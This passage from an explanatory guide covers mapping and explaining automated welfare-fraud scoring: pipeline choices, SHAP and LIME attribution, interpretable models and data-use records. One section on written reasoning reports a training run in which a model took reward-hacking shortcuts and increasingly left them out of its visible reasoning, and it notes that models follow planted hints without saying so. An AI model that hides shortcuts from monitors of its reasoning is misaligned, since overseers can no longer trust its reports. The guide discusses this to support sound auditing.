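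Tracing one flagged claim reveals only one route through the pipeline. The mapmaker should also trace a claim that went to appeal and one that the software paid automatically. The automatically paid claim has no letter, so that trace should start from the payment.

### Deciding what counts as a choice

For choices about data, a good starting point is the "judgement calls" heading in *3.4.1.2 Data Curation*, a chapter of Partnership on AI's ABOUT ML document. It covers the calls people make when they create, correct, annotate, strike out, weigh or enrich data. Common examples are where the data comes from, which people to include, what to filter out, where to put thresholds, and whether one feature can stand in for another. Partnership on AI accepts that recording every call would be too burdensome, so it advises teams to record the major ones, meaning those that depart furthest from the norms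 of their field.

That test misses too many choices when the decisions are about people. If every supplier trains its fraud model on past benefit reductions, none of them departs from the norm, so none has to record that choice, however much it matters to claimants. A better test is whether a different choice would have changed the result for some of them. The twelve-month rule passes because it moved the tenant from 74 to 83. For each choice that passes, the map should give the person who made it, the date, the reason and the options they rejected, which Cobbe and colleagues also consider worth recording.

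Discretion in individual cases often comes from the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2007, updated by Australian agencies in 2019) tells officials to map where a decision involves judgement or discretion. Typical signs in the law are the word "may", a range of options, a broad standard such as "fit and proper person", and a requirement that the official be satisfied of something before acting.

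Suppose that under the city's legislation it "may" suspend payment when it doubts a claim. An official could then consider whether a family can manage without the money. By suspending all 5,000 flagged claims automatically, the city has replaced that judgement with a cut-off, and the map should mark where this happened. The Ombudsman warns agencies not to let a system constrain a discretion that the law gives to an official. It is less clear how far an agency may automate such a discretion, and according to the 2019 guide, the courts had not settled the question.

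The guide also recommends citing the source of each rule, a section of law or policy, next to the rule in the software. This is meant to help with maintenance, but it also exposes hidden choices. The rules "suspend above 80" and "ignore rent figures after twelve months" have no source in the city's legislation, so somebody must have chosen them.

### Choices that maps usually miss

Britain has a real system like the invented city's. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gives every housing-benefit claim a risk score and pays local councils to review claims. Its instructions to councils show many choices that a diagram of the model would leave out.

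The target, the outcome that the model learns to predict, is the easiest choice to overlook because it looks like a description of the problem. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool helps child-welfare staff decide how much attention to give a case. As *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes it, the tool estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. But the staff want to know whether the child is in danger. Because officials decide who enters foster care, the tool partly predicts what officials will do. The American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, examines how such design choices can function as policy decisions. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists a system's objective and its relationship to the ideal criteria for the decision as separate things to disclose. A map needs both because the human choice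 is to use an objective that differs from those criteria.

The British model's target is unclear even from official answers. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, a list of questions from councils last updated in December 2021, describes the score in one answer as the probability of a change in entitlement. Elsewhere a council asks why the risk model counts only reductions. DWP replies that unreported reductions far exceed increases in number and value, and that combining the two would be complicated. That reply concerns an indicator of how well each council manages its claims, so a mapmaker would have to ask whether the score for each household also ignores people who receive too little.

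Label definitions determine which past cases count as examples of the target. If a claimant doesn't answer a review letter and the council then suspends and ends the claim, DWP allows the council to record a successful review with a decrease in benefit. If a claim moves to Universal Credit, the newer benefit, halfway through a review, DWP assumes that the review caused the change, whatever the real reason. These definitions may be convenient for measuring workload, but a model trained on the results would partly learn to predict who fails to answer letters. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, a notice to claimants, gives them one month to complete a review before the council suspends the claim, so someone who spends five weeks in hospital could easily have their claim suspended.

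Exclusion rules can apply after the model runs as well as before. According to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026), the department still scores every live claim but now funds reviews only of certain pension-age claims. A working-age claimant therefore has a risk score but is excluded from the funded reviews, and nobody could tell this from a description of the model. Exclusions also affect training. Partnership on AI suggests recording what proportion of the raw data a team filtered out and why.

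A cut-off often reflects the number of staff more than the level of risk. In 2021, DWP marked the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country as high priority, so a household could join the list only because other households' scores had fallen. The invented city also based its cut-off of 80 on staff capacity, and as a result it suspends payments to 3,800 households that were receiving the right amount. If the city flagged only the 2,500 highest-scoring claims, and these included 900 of the incorrect ones, it would spare 2,200 correctly paid households and miss 300 more errors. Which cut-off is better depends on how a few weeks without rent money affect a family, and a data analyst is no better placed to judge that than a councillor.

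The order of the work queue matters most when a claimant is waiting for money. The city's team has to review about 20 claims per working day, so if the system flags a month's worth of claims at once, the last household waits about a month. If the team takes the highest scores first, the households least likely to have an error wait longest. DWP tells councils that they need not follow its score order, so the order is a local choice. It suggests money as the criterion, telling councils to use local knowledge to find the most changes, or the most valuable ones.

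*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that staff shortages make the order matter even more. Under strict ranking, an agency serves each group fully before moving to the next, so the groups below the point where resources run out get nothing. Suppose 400 suspended households are waiting in four equal score bands, and illness limits the team to 250 reviews that month. The top two bands get all their reviews, the third gets half, and the bottom band gets none. An equal split would give each band 62 or 63. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink. Their model is deliberately simple, and real caseworkers may take an urgent case out of turn. If they do, the map should include that too.

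A supplier's default settings are choices that the deployer has accepted, often without seeing them. DWP warns councils that their software suppliers may not have copied its outcome codes exactly. Some suppliers have added a filter that removes recently reviewed claims, and councils without one can use an Excel spreadsheet that another council made. Two councils with the same risk file may therefore have different lists of claims. The mapmaker can ask each supplier for every adjustable setting, its current value and who last changed it. A setting that nobody has changed is a default, and somebody at the city should decide whether to keep it.

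Developers cannot always give a reason for a choice. Partnership on AI notes that they sometimes adjust a model until the result "looks right". The accurate entry is then "no recorded reason", because an explanation invented later will mislead an investigator more than a gap would.

### The housing-benefit pipeline in full

The table sets out the city's pipeline in the order in which things happen to a claim.

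| Stage | Input | Output | Responsible role and supplier | Choices to mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Estimates of money lost to error | A contract for a scoring system | Head of benefits | The city looks for errors by scoring claims and does not check a random selection |
| Data collection | Claim forms, payroll data and rent figures | One record per claim | Benefits data team | The form asks for one monthly income, though some tenants' pay varies from week to week |
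| Preparation | Claim records with gaps | A table that the model can read | City analyst, using the supplier's import tool | The analyst leaves claims that lasted under three months out of the training data; the tool treats rent figures over twelve months old as missing |
| Model building | Three years of past reviews | A trained model | Supplier's developers | The target is a review that ended in a lower award; claims that ended after an unanswered letter count |
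| Scoring | 100,000 claims a year | A score from 0 to 100 for each claim | City IT team, running the supplier's software | The city scores a twelfth of the claims each month |
| Threshold | 100,000 scores | 5,000 flagged claims and 95,000 others | Operations manager | The manager set the cut-off at 80 to match the team's capacity |
| Action | Flagged and unflagged claims | 5,000 suspensions with letters, and 95,000 automatic payments | Operations manager, using the supplier's software | The city suspends payment before anyone opens the file |
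| Human review | Flagged claims with their files and scores | A decision on each suspended claim | Caseworkers and their team leader | The team leader puts the highest scores first; caseworkers judge the evidence |
| Appeal | The claimant's objection and the file | A confirmed or changed decision | Appeals officer | The officer decides whether to look again at the data behind the score |

These are the same nine stages as in the bank's loan decision, but action now comes before human review. The bank's officer decided before the refusal letter went out, whereas the city's caseworker can only restore the tenant's payments after they have stopped, when the tenant may already have missed her rent. A standard template that puts review before action would hide this difference.

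The last column also shows that the city counts underpayments as serious errors, but the supplier's developers trained the model to find reviews that ended in a lower award. The model will therefore be poor at finding households that receive too little, and if it does flag one, the city suspends even the inadequate payment it was getting. Nobody had to approve this mismatch, because one team wrote the definition of a serious error and another company chose what the model was trained to find.

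The map should include the counts, although a real city would not know all of them. Its caseworkers could find out how many of the 5,000 flagged claims were wrong, but they never open the other 95,000 files. We know about the 800 missed errors only because the example is invented. A real map should mark the number of missed errors as "unknown" unless the city has checked a random sample of unflagged claims.

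The supplier appears in four of the nine rows, so the city cannot finish the map alone. Cobbe and colleagues advise organisations to make sure they can audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. It is easier to put these powers in the contract than to ask for them after a complaint.

### How fine the map should be

Cobbe and colleagues define a point of review as anywhere a person acts or decides, or a technical component processes data. Taken literally, that definition would produce thousands of entries for a benefits office. A more practical rule is to add a row when responsibility passes to someone else, when claims split onto different routes, or when a different choice would change some people's results. The import tool's date-format conversions can then share one row, but the twelve-month rule needs its own.

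The same rule also keeps apart some steps that an engineer might merge. Applying the cut-off and suspending the payment need separate boxes, even though the software does both at almost the same time, because the manager could keep the cut-off at 80 and stop suspending payments until a caseworker has looked at the file. If the map showed only one box, nobody reading it would notice that option.

Partnership on AI recommends more technical detail for people who use or change a system, and short documents for the people it affects. The city can keep the full table for staff and auditors and give tenants a single page. The city can leave the import tool off that page, but it has to tell tenants that it suspends payment before it reviews the claim.

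Cobbe and colleagues point out that incomplete records can make a problem appear to lie in the wrong place, and uneven detail can do the same. If the city describes human review in ten rows and data preparation in one, anyone investigating the tenant's suspension will start with the caseworkers and may never check the rent figure.

The map also needs a date. The Ombudsman advises agencies to keep earlier versions of their rules, because officials sometimes have to decide backdated claims. If the manager lowers the cut-off to 75 in June, an appeals officer who hears the tenant's case in July still needs the map from March.

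### Checking the map with staff

The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants project teams to include people who deal with the public, such as call-centre staff. Going through a file from the day before with a caseworker, asking at each step what she looked at and did next, is more useful than having the city's managers email the map round for comments. Most staff will probably approve an emailed map without much thought. Somebody outside the caseworker's chain of command should interview her, since few people will demonstrate a shortcut in front of their own manager.

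A map drawn from the design tends to be too tidy. It shows claims only moving forward, never being sent back for a missing document. It leaves out spreadsheets, phone calls and paper lists, and lists the responsible party as "the department" rather than a role someone could phone. It also omits workarounds, even though the Ombudsman's guide recommends them when an agency cannot fix an error immediately. If a system has run for five years and its map shows no workarounds, the mapmaker probably hasn't spoken to the people who use it.

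System records are better evidence than a design document, but they can also mislead. In its 2026 instructions, DWP tells councils to log full case reviews under a code for high-risk-score referrals, even if they found the case in some other way. Anyone drawing the map from those logs would credit the model with selecting cases that council staff had picked. Dates can also be wrong. DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 12/2025 lite* (2025) asks councils not to store up their own notes of reviews for a later bulk upload, though it concedes that this is possible. If a council does this, the system may show a month's reviews starting and ending on the same afternoon.

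Trial figures on a map are another common sign that it was drawn from the design. DWP used a pilot to justify scoring all housing-benefit claims. In that pilot, two out of three "high risk" cases that councils reviewed had the wrong amount of benefit. In *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the campaign group Big Brother Watch used data from three years of actual use and concluded that the model was underperforming. The numbers on a map should therefore come from the latest full year of operation, or be clearly labelled as pilot figures if no others exist.

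## Stating what can be inspected at each stage, and where explanation of the model stops

The city's map names the supplier's developers as the people who built the model. An appeals officer reading it can't tell whether she may open the model, rerun the tenant's score, or only see the score of 83. An inspection statement adds this information for each stage. A stage is inspectable if a stated person can examine its inputs, workings or outputs by a stated method. "The system is fully auditable" is of little use to the officer because it leaves out the person and the method.

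### What the statement contains

Each statement has five entries:

- **Material:** the data, code, weights, prompts, outputs or staff notes that somebody can examine. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and prompts are the written instructions that a language model receives.
- **People:** the roles that have access, such as a city analyst, an outside auditor or the claimant.
- **Method:** reading the code, rerunning a case, changing an input to see what happens, or interviewing staff.
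- **Reproducibility:** whether a rerun gives the same result, and what the organisation has to keep to make a rerun possible.
- **Closed parts:** what some or all people cannot examine, and why.

For the city's scoring stage, the statement could read: "City analysts can see every input to a score and can reproduce any score from the past two years by rerunning a stored copy of the model. A city-appointed auditor may examine the weights at the supplier's office but may not copy them, because the supplier treats them as a trade secret. Claimants can ask for their own inputs and score. Nobody, including the supplier, can fully explain in words how the model combines the inputs."

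The supplier restricts access to the model's weights, but a better contract or a court order could change that. Neither could produce a full explanation of the model, because nobody has one. Organisations often call both problems a "black box", so readers cannot tell whether a regulator could learn more by demanding access.

The ICO's *Documentation* page suggests that organisations record whether they could have used a highly interpretable model and, if not, why not. If they choose an opaque one, they should also record how they will explain its results and how uncertain those explanations are. The regulator expects less detail for a system that recommends films than for one that helps recruit staff.

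### Four kinds of system

The table applies the format to systems that the city and the bank might use. The city's benefit calculator follows written rules, the bank's credit score is a sum of points, and the city's error score comes from a neural network the city bought. The city also sends claimants' letters to a language model run by a technology company, which summarises them for caseworkers.

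| System | What staff can examine, and how | Can they reproduce a result? | What is closed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules engine | Every rule and its legal source; they can follow one claim step by step | Yes, with the rules in force that day | Usually nothing |
| Linear score | Every weight and input; they can redo the sum by hand | Yes | The bank may hide the weights from applicants to prevent gaming |
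| Purchased neural network | Inputs and outputs; they can rerun a claim with altered inputs | Yes, if they kept the model version and the prepared data | Weights and training data, as trade secrets; a full account in words, because nobody has one |
| Language model over the internet | The prompt, letter, settings and summary; they can repeat or vary the request | Often not exactly | Weights, training data and usually the full written reasoning, because the company keeps them; a full account in words, because nobody has one |

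A system's result can still be wrong when people can read its workings. Suppose the bank's score starts at 540, adds 3 points for each £1,000 of income and subtracts 40 for each missed payment. The woman who scored 615 has missed no payments, and the bank has recorded her income as £25,000. Anyone can check that 540 plus 75 makes 615, but they cannot tell from the sum that the £25,000 is an analyst's guess from her postcode, or that her real income of £35,000 would have given her 645.

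A neural network passes the inputs through layers of arithmetic, each combining the results of the one before. Even a small network can have thousands of weights, and most of them have no meaning on their own. An auditor with full access could recalculate the tenant's 83 exactly without learning why it was 83. The recalculation also depends on the stages before the model. If the city kept only her original form and the supplier has since dropped the twelve-month rule, the same model will return 74.

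A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same letter can produce two different summaries. The company may also replace the model with a new version. Some settings affect the output too. For example, Google Cloud's documentation lists several levels of "thinking" for its models, with defaults that vary by model. If a statement names the model but not the level, an auditor doesn't have enough information to repeat the request.

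### How attribution methods divide up a score

Nobody can read reasons off a neural network's weights, so organisations often use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has produced a score. Attribution methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, give each input a share of that score.

Suppose the tenant's claim differs from an ordinary one in three ways: the rent figure is missing, the income on the form doesn't match payroll records, and a second adult lives in the home. An analyst runs the model on every combination of the tenant's values and the ordinary ones.

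| Inputs with the tenant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the ordinary claim) | 40 |
| Rent | 64 |
| Income | 52 |
| Second adult | 46 |
| Rent and income | 78 |
| Rent and second adult | 71 |
| Income and second adult | 74 |
| All three (her actual claim) | 83 |

SHAP starts from the ordinary claim and switches the inputs to the tenant's values one at a time. The effect of each switch depends on the order. The missing rent adds 24 points if it comes first (from 40 to 64) but only 9 if it comes last (from 74 to 83). Three inputs have six possible orders, so SHAP takes the average over all six:

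Missing rent = (24 + 24 + 26 + 25 + 9 + 9) ÷ 6 = 19.5

The same calculation gives 15 for income and 8.5 for the second adult. These averages are called Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them to share out winnings in a game. They always add up to the whole gap, here the 43 points between 40 and 83. With dozens of inputs, there are too many orders to try, so software samples them or takes shortcuts.

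LIME creates many variants of the case, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear model that gives the closest variants the most weight. A simplified version uses only the tenant's claim and three variants, each with one input reset to its ordinary value, which score 74, 71 and 78. The linear model that fits all four scores assigns 9 points to the missing rent, 12 to income and 5 to the second adult.

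| Input | SHAP | Simplified LIME | Score if only this input had been ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rent | 19.5 | 9 | 74 |
| Income mismatch | 15 | 12 | 71 |
| Second adult | 8.5 | 5 | 78 |

SHAP ranks the missing rent first and LIME ranks income first. Both rankings are correct because the methods measure different things. SHAP divides the whole difference between the tenant's score and an ordinary claim's score among the inputs, while LIME describes how the score changes for claims close to hers. A letter that gives her "the main reason" without naming the method leaves out that the reason depends on which method was chosen.

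The analyst also chooses the ordinary claim used for comparison. If that claim comes from a household that also has a second adult, the starting score is 46, and SHAP assigns 20 points to income and 17 to the missing rent, reversing their order without a change of method. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies this calculation to the reasons for refusing credit and averages it over several reference applicants. This makes the result less dependent on one comparison, but someone still has to choose the applicants. The method also combines facts from two people without checking that the combination is plausible, so part of an explanation may rest on how the model treats applicants who could not exist.

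### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have produced a different outcome. Software searches for the smallest such change, using a rule for what counts as small and a list of inputs it must not alter. Here a score of 83 led to suspension because the cut-off was 80. Any of the three changes in the table would have kept the tenant's payments going, including the one involving the second adult, an input that both attribution methods ranked last.

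The city then has to decide which one to tell her. "You would have been paid if you lived alone" is true of the model, but it might lead her to ask a relative to move out. "You would have been paid if we had a current rent figure" tells her what to send in. The answer also depends on the date. With a cut-off of 75, living alone would no longer have been enough, because that variant scores 78.

A counterfactual is the easiest of these explanations to verify, because an auditor can enter the changed input into the stored model and check the score. It does not show how much the other inputs mattered. SHAP can show how the score differs from that of a named reference claim, and LIME approximates how the model behaves near one case. None of the three can show that an input was correct, that the city was entitled to use it, or that it is related to error in real households. The twelve-month rule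 would not appear in any of them. "Missing rent" is a good lead, but someone still has to find out why the figure is missing when the tenant reported it.

### How far the methods disagree in practice

Published comparisons of SHAP and LIME vary widely in how much the two methods agree. On credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that they shared eight of their ten most important inputs across the whole dataset but ranked them differently. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. On suspicious computer logins, *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) found that the methods agreed on the top three inputs in 91.4% of 500 cases. The disagreements mostly involved two inputs with nearly equal values. This suggests that a ranking is safer when one input is far ahead, and that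 a letter shouldn't call an input the main reason if the second is close behind.

Two ways of calculating SHAP can give different results. *XALIGN* (2026) used German credit data to compare LIME with TreeSHAP, which is designed for models made of decision trees, and KernelSHAP, which works with any model. In both the TreeSHAP and LIME results, several of the older age bands lowered the output, but in the KernelSHAP results, age had almost no effect except for the youngest borrowers. A bank accused of age discrimination would have a reason to report whichever method favoured it. The paper recommends presenting such results as uncertain instead of choosing one.

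Data preparation affects explanations too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment where researchers grouped people's ages into bands without changing the model. The predicted outcome changed for at most 5.8% of people. Across the tests, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP values but no change in outcome. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the researchers repeated the same explanation. An inspection statement should therefore record how the analyst coded the inputs, which reference cases the method used, and whether repeated runs agree.

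Turning the numbers into a letter adds another step. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines explanations that a language model writes from the three largest SHAP values and a profile of the person. The profile includes protected attributes, which the prediction model did not use. If the city wrote to tenants this way, it would need a separate inspection statement for the letter-writing model, because that model could add a reason that played no part in the score.

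### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models instead of opaque ones. She thinks that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can seriously harm society. An explanation that matched a model in every case could replace the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases, and the person reading it can't tell whether theirs is one of them. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself.

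The argument depends on such models being accurate enough. Many models can fit the same data almost equally well, and researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) suggests searching the set for models that are easier to understand or fairer. If the set contains a simple model, an organisation that picks an opaque one loses an explanation for very little gain in accuracy. Rudin and her co-authors report in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that simple and accurate models exist for many real datasets, though nobody can guarantee one for a new problem.

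Recent evidence mostly supports Rudin for data that fits in a table, such as loan applications and benefit claims. The strongest interpretable model is the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the values, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of leading opaque models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested this on heart-disease data, where the explainable boosting machine scored 0.843 and the best opaque model scored 0.844. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the best opaque model took more than 19 minutes.

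One health survey can't settle the matter for every dataset, and larger comparisons have had more mixed results. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a claim contains an error, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably indicate which method would perform best. A city would have to try several on its own claims. The study did not include opaque models, so it cannot show whether interpretable methods are less accurate, or by how much.

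*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, gives more support to the other side. Its best results came from combining many models, which is about the hardest arrangement to inspect, and plain linear models ranked far below. Newer "foundation models" for tables, which are trained in advance on large collections of artificial datasets, may widen the gap. *TabTune* (2025), which describes a software library for using these models, reports gains of 2 to 4 percentage points over boosted trees, a popular opaque method. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that gains on four datasets were typically under 1 point and that the models needed much more computing power to run.

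One percentage point of accuracy could matter, since it represents 1,000 of the city's 100,000 claims a year. But accuracy is a poor way to compare models. The city's model classifies 95,400 claims correctly, whereas a model that never flagged anything would classify 98,000 correctly and find no errors. The city should compare models by how many households they would wrongly suspend and how many serious errors they would miss.

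"Interpretable" models can also be too complicated to understand. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that some have curves so irregular that a practitioner can't check them against what is known about the subject. Koike's simpler version restricts each pair of inputs to a smooth bump. On six datasets it matched standard additive models and came close to the more complex ones. An organisation that claims its model is interpretable should therefore show that a caseworker or auditor has managed to interpret it.

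*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximate explanations can still produce scientific knowledge if researchers test them properly. That standard is reasonable for a scientist looking for patterns across thousands of cases, but it is less helpful to the tenant, who needs to know about a single case.

For tabular data, it seems fair to expect an organisation to show that it tried an interpretable model and that the opaque one did better by an amount that matters to the people affected. Rudin's case is weaker for free text and images. No linear score can summarise a tenant's letter about a hospital stay, so the city would have to use a language model or pay someone to read it.

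### A language model's written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce this text in the same way as the rest of their output, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer. Suppose the city uses its language model to mark letters as urgent or routine, and the model writes that the tenant has £2,000 in savings and marks her letter as routine. A caseworker would naturally take the savings as the reason, but the model may have marked the letter as routine because of something else.

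Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps matter in a model's reasoning. They stopped the model after each step of a maths problem, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two almost identical steps each raised the possibility of an error in the setup. One made no difference, while the other increased the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result the measurements allowed.

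The same experiments suggest that the result is often settled early. In 24% of a small model's responses, the model was already likely from the first step to reach the right answer. With its longer "thinking" mode switched on, that share rose to 61%. These were small models doing maths, so the figures may not apply to a large model reading letters. According to work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), how faithfully reasoning reflects computation depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

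Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, earning a good grade without doing the task as intended. The share of these shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% at the end. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for Gemini 4 Argon.

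Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the frequency of those words stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and did not feed into any released model. Still, anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

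Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a problem than of its absence. The city should investigate if the text mentions a claimant's nationality, but nationality may have affected the answer even if the text doesn't mention it. Researchers have planted hints in questions and found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it, as Du and colleagues recount.

The city can run a similar test without access to the model's internals. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes changing the facts presented as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. A caseworker could delete the £2,000 from the tenant's letter and resubmit it several times, because the output varies. If the letter is still marked as routine, the savings were not decisive. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*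 (2026) lists related tests, such as inserting a mistake into the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

Customers may not see the model's original reasoning. In the developer-forum thread *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, Richard_Davey complains that Google's service returns unpredictable summaries that do not look like the model's actual reasoning. An inspection statement should specify whether staff see the full reasoning, a summary or nothing.

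### What interpretability research can add

Interpretability researchers try to look beyond a model's written reasoning by examining the numbers inside the model as it runs. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares these internal states with the written reasoning at successive points, and finds that the two develop more similarly when the reasoning is faithful. But similarity may not be enough. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened on concepts inside a model to see which ones drove its answer, and found that the written reasoning sometimes left out important ones. They conclude that only causal tests of this kind can establish faithfulness.

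Work on models for tables is at an earlier stage. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) is, by its own account, the first study of the inner workings of one popular foundation model. It found some interpretable structure but describes current understanding as very limited. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) rebuilt the last layer of such models so that each prediction is a weighted average of past cases. The rebuilt models performed about as well as the originals on 55 datasets. With such a model, an appeals officer could look up which past claims contributed most to the tenant's score, although the list would be little use if the weight were spread over thousands of claims.

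Researchers can find particular concepts in a model and test whether those concepts affect its output, but they cannot yet give the officer a complete and reliable account of one decision. Most of these methods also need access to the model's internals, which a customer using a model over the internet doesn't have. The city can still describe [which data it uses and for what purpose](#), because that does not depend on understanding the model.

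### Reasons for closing a stage

An organisation may have good reasons to keep part of a pipeline from some readers. The guidance to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* discusses gaming of the system, cybersecurity and intellectual property. It says a public body should preferably publish its record with some fields redacted and a short reason for each redaction. It recommends completing the record internally even if none of it can be published, which it says should be rare.

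Trade secrets can justify keeping a supplier's weights and code from competitors, but not hiding the city's own choices, such as the cut-off of 80, or basic facts such as what the model predicts and how often it is wrong. The guidance advises officials to go through the form's questions with a reluctant supplier, which require only general information. A regulator or court may also be able to examine material that the public cannot, as the EU's Court of Justice held in the Austrian credit case.

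The risk of gaming is a more convincing reason to withhold some details than others. A dishonest claimant who knew which combinations of answers kept a score below 80 could use them. But a claimant who knew the twelve-month rule would benefit by sending in a current rent figure, which the city wants. Keeping that rule secret mainly hurt the honest tenant. A useful test is whether people could lower their score by supplying accurate information or only by lying. According to the guidance, a body can often describe how a tool fits into the decision even if it has to keep the technical design vague.

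**Security** covers details that would help an attacker. The city might show its language model's exact prompt to auditors but keep it from the public, because somebody could use it to write a letter that manipulates the model. The guidance calls obscurity a weak defence, and if publishing a general description would put a system at risk, the system probably needs repair anyway.

**Privacy** matters for the past claimants who appear in the training data and in the tenant's list of similar cases. The city can publish the fields it used, the years covered and the number of records without releasing anyone's file. Auditors may need to see real files, under controlled access. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything creates privacy risks, so the city should not keep every draft and keystroke in case an inspector wants them.

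For each closed part, the statement should say why it is closed, who approved that decision, who can still see the material, and when the decision will be reconsidered. The city's entry might read: "We do not publish the model's weights because our contract protects them. The head of benefits agreed to this in January. The auditor can examine the weights, and we will seek wider access when the contract comes up for renewal next year."

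## Describing which data is used and for what

A data-use description records which data enters a system, where it comes from, at which stage the system uses it and for what purpose. Nobody can fully explain in words how the city's model turned the tenant's data into a score of 83, but the city can say that the model received no rent figure for her, that the supplier's import tool had discarded the figure she reported, and that a score above 80 suspends her payments.

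### Why opaque models make data descriptions more important

Anyone with access can check a data-use description, however complex the model is, and many complaints require only facts that can be checked this way. For example, an auditor can open the stored input file to see whether the rent field was blank. The claim form shows when the tenant reported her rent, and the software settings show what happens to a claim that scores 83.

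| Ground of challenge | What a claimant might say | What the claimant has to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | "I earn £900 a month, not £1,900" | The income figure the model used |
| Stale or missing data | "I told you my rent fourteen months ago" | That the field was blank, and why |
| Irrelevant data | "The time of day I phone you has nothing to do with my rent" | That the model uses call times |
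| Unlawful purpose | "I sent my son's medical letter to get a bigger flat, not for a fraud check" | That the city reused the letter |

The last ground exists because the GDPR generally bars an organisation from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for.

Partnership on AI also argues that documenting the development process, the datasets and the connections around a model is all the more important because it is hard to see how the model reaches an outcome. This is a good reason to put effort into describing data, but it doesn't show that the people affected could do anything with the documentation.

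Cobbe and colleagues fill that gap with the example of English judges, who can often review a decision without knowing how the model works. A judge can examine the factors and data behind the decision, as well as any inferences the system made about the person.

Input records can prove that the model received a claimant's age, but not that age changed the score. A mistake in the data may also have no effect on the result. Checking whether an input or a mistake mattered requires rerunning the model with a different value, as when an analyst restored the tenant's rent figure and got 74. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) therefore argues that people who want to contest a decision should get the values the model used about them, a limited number of queries with alternative values, and a way to add information.

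*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) offers a useful test, under which a fact helps somebody contest a decision only if they can use it as grounds for demanding that the organisation revoke the decision. The discarded rent figure passes this test, but "You would have been paid if you lived alone" fails because it doesn't identify anything the city did wrong.

### What people ask about

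Cobbe and colleagues claim, but do not test, that people care more about a system's purpose, role and outcomes than about its inner workings. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Information That Matters*. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half considered an algorithm that predicts jobseekers' chances of employment, and half considered a health wristband for older people. Each participant had to decide whether to adopt the system. They had 15 minutes to ask anything, then another 15 minutes after receiving a list of typical questions about AI.

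The participants asked 89 questions about how people would use the system and 69 about its context, including 18 about the intention behind it. They asked 31 questions about which facts the system considers and why. Nearly all of these concerned the employment algorithm, and most came before participants saw the list. Most questions about training data came afterwards.

The largest group of questions, 187 in total, was about the system's specifications, including its inputs, logic, errors and limits. Many of these came only after the prompt, but participants also asked about errors and limits unprompted, so the claim that people have little interest in how a system works is too strong. People who saw high risks tended to ask why anyone wanted the system, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how it operated.

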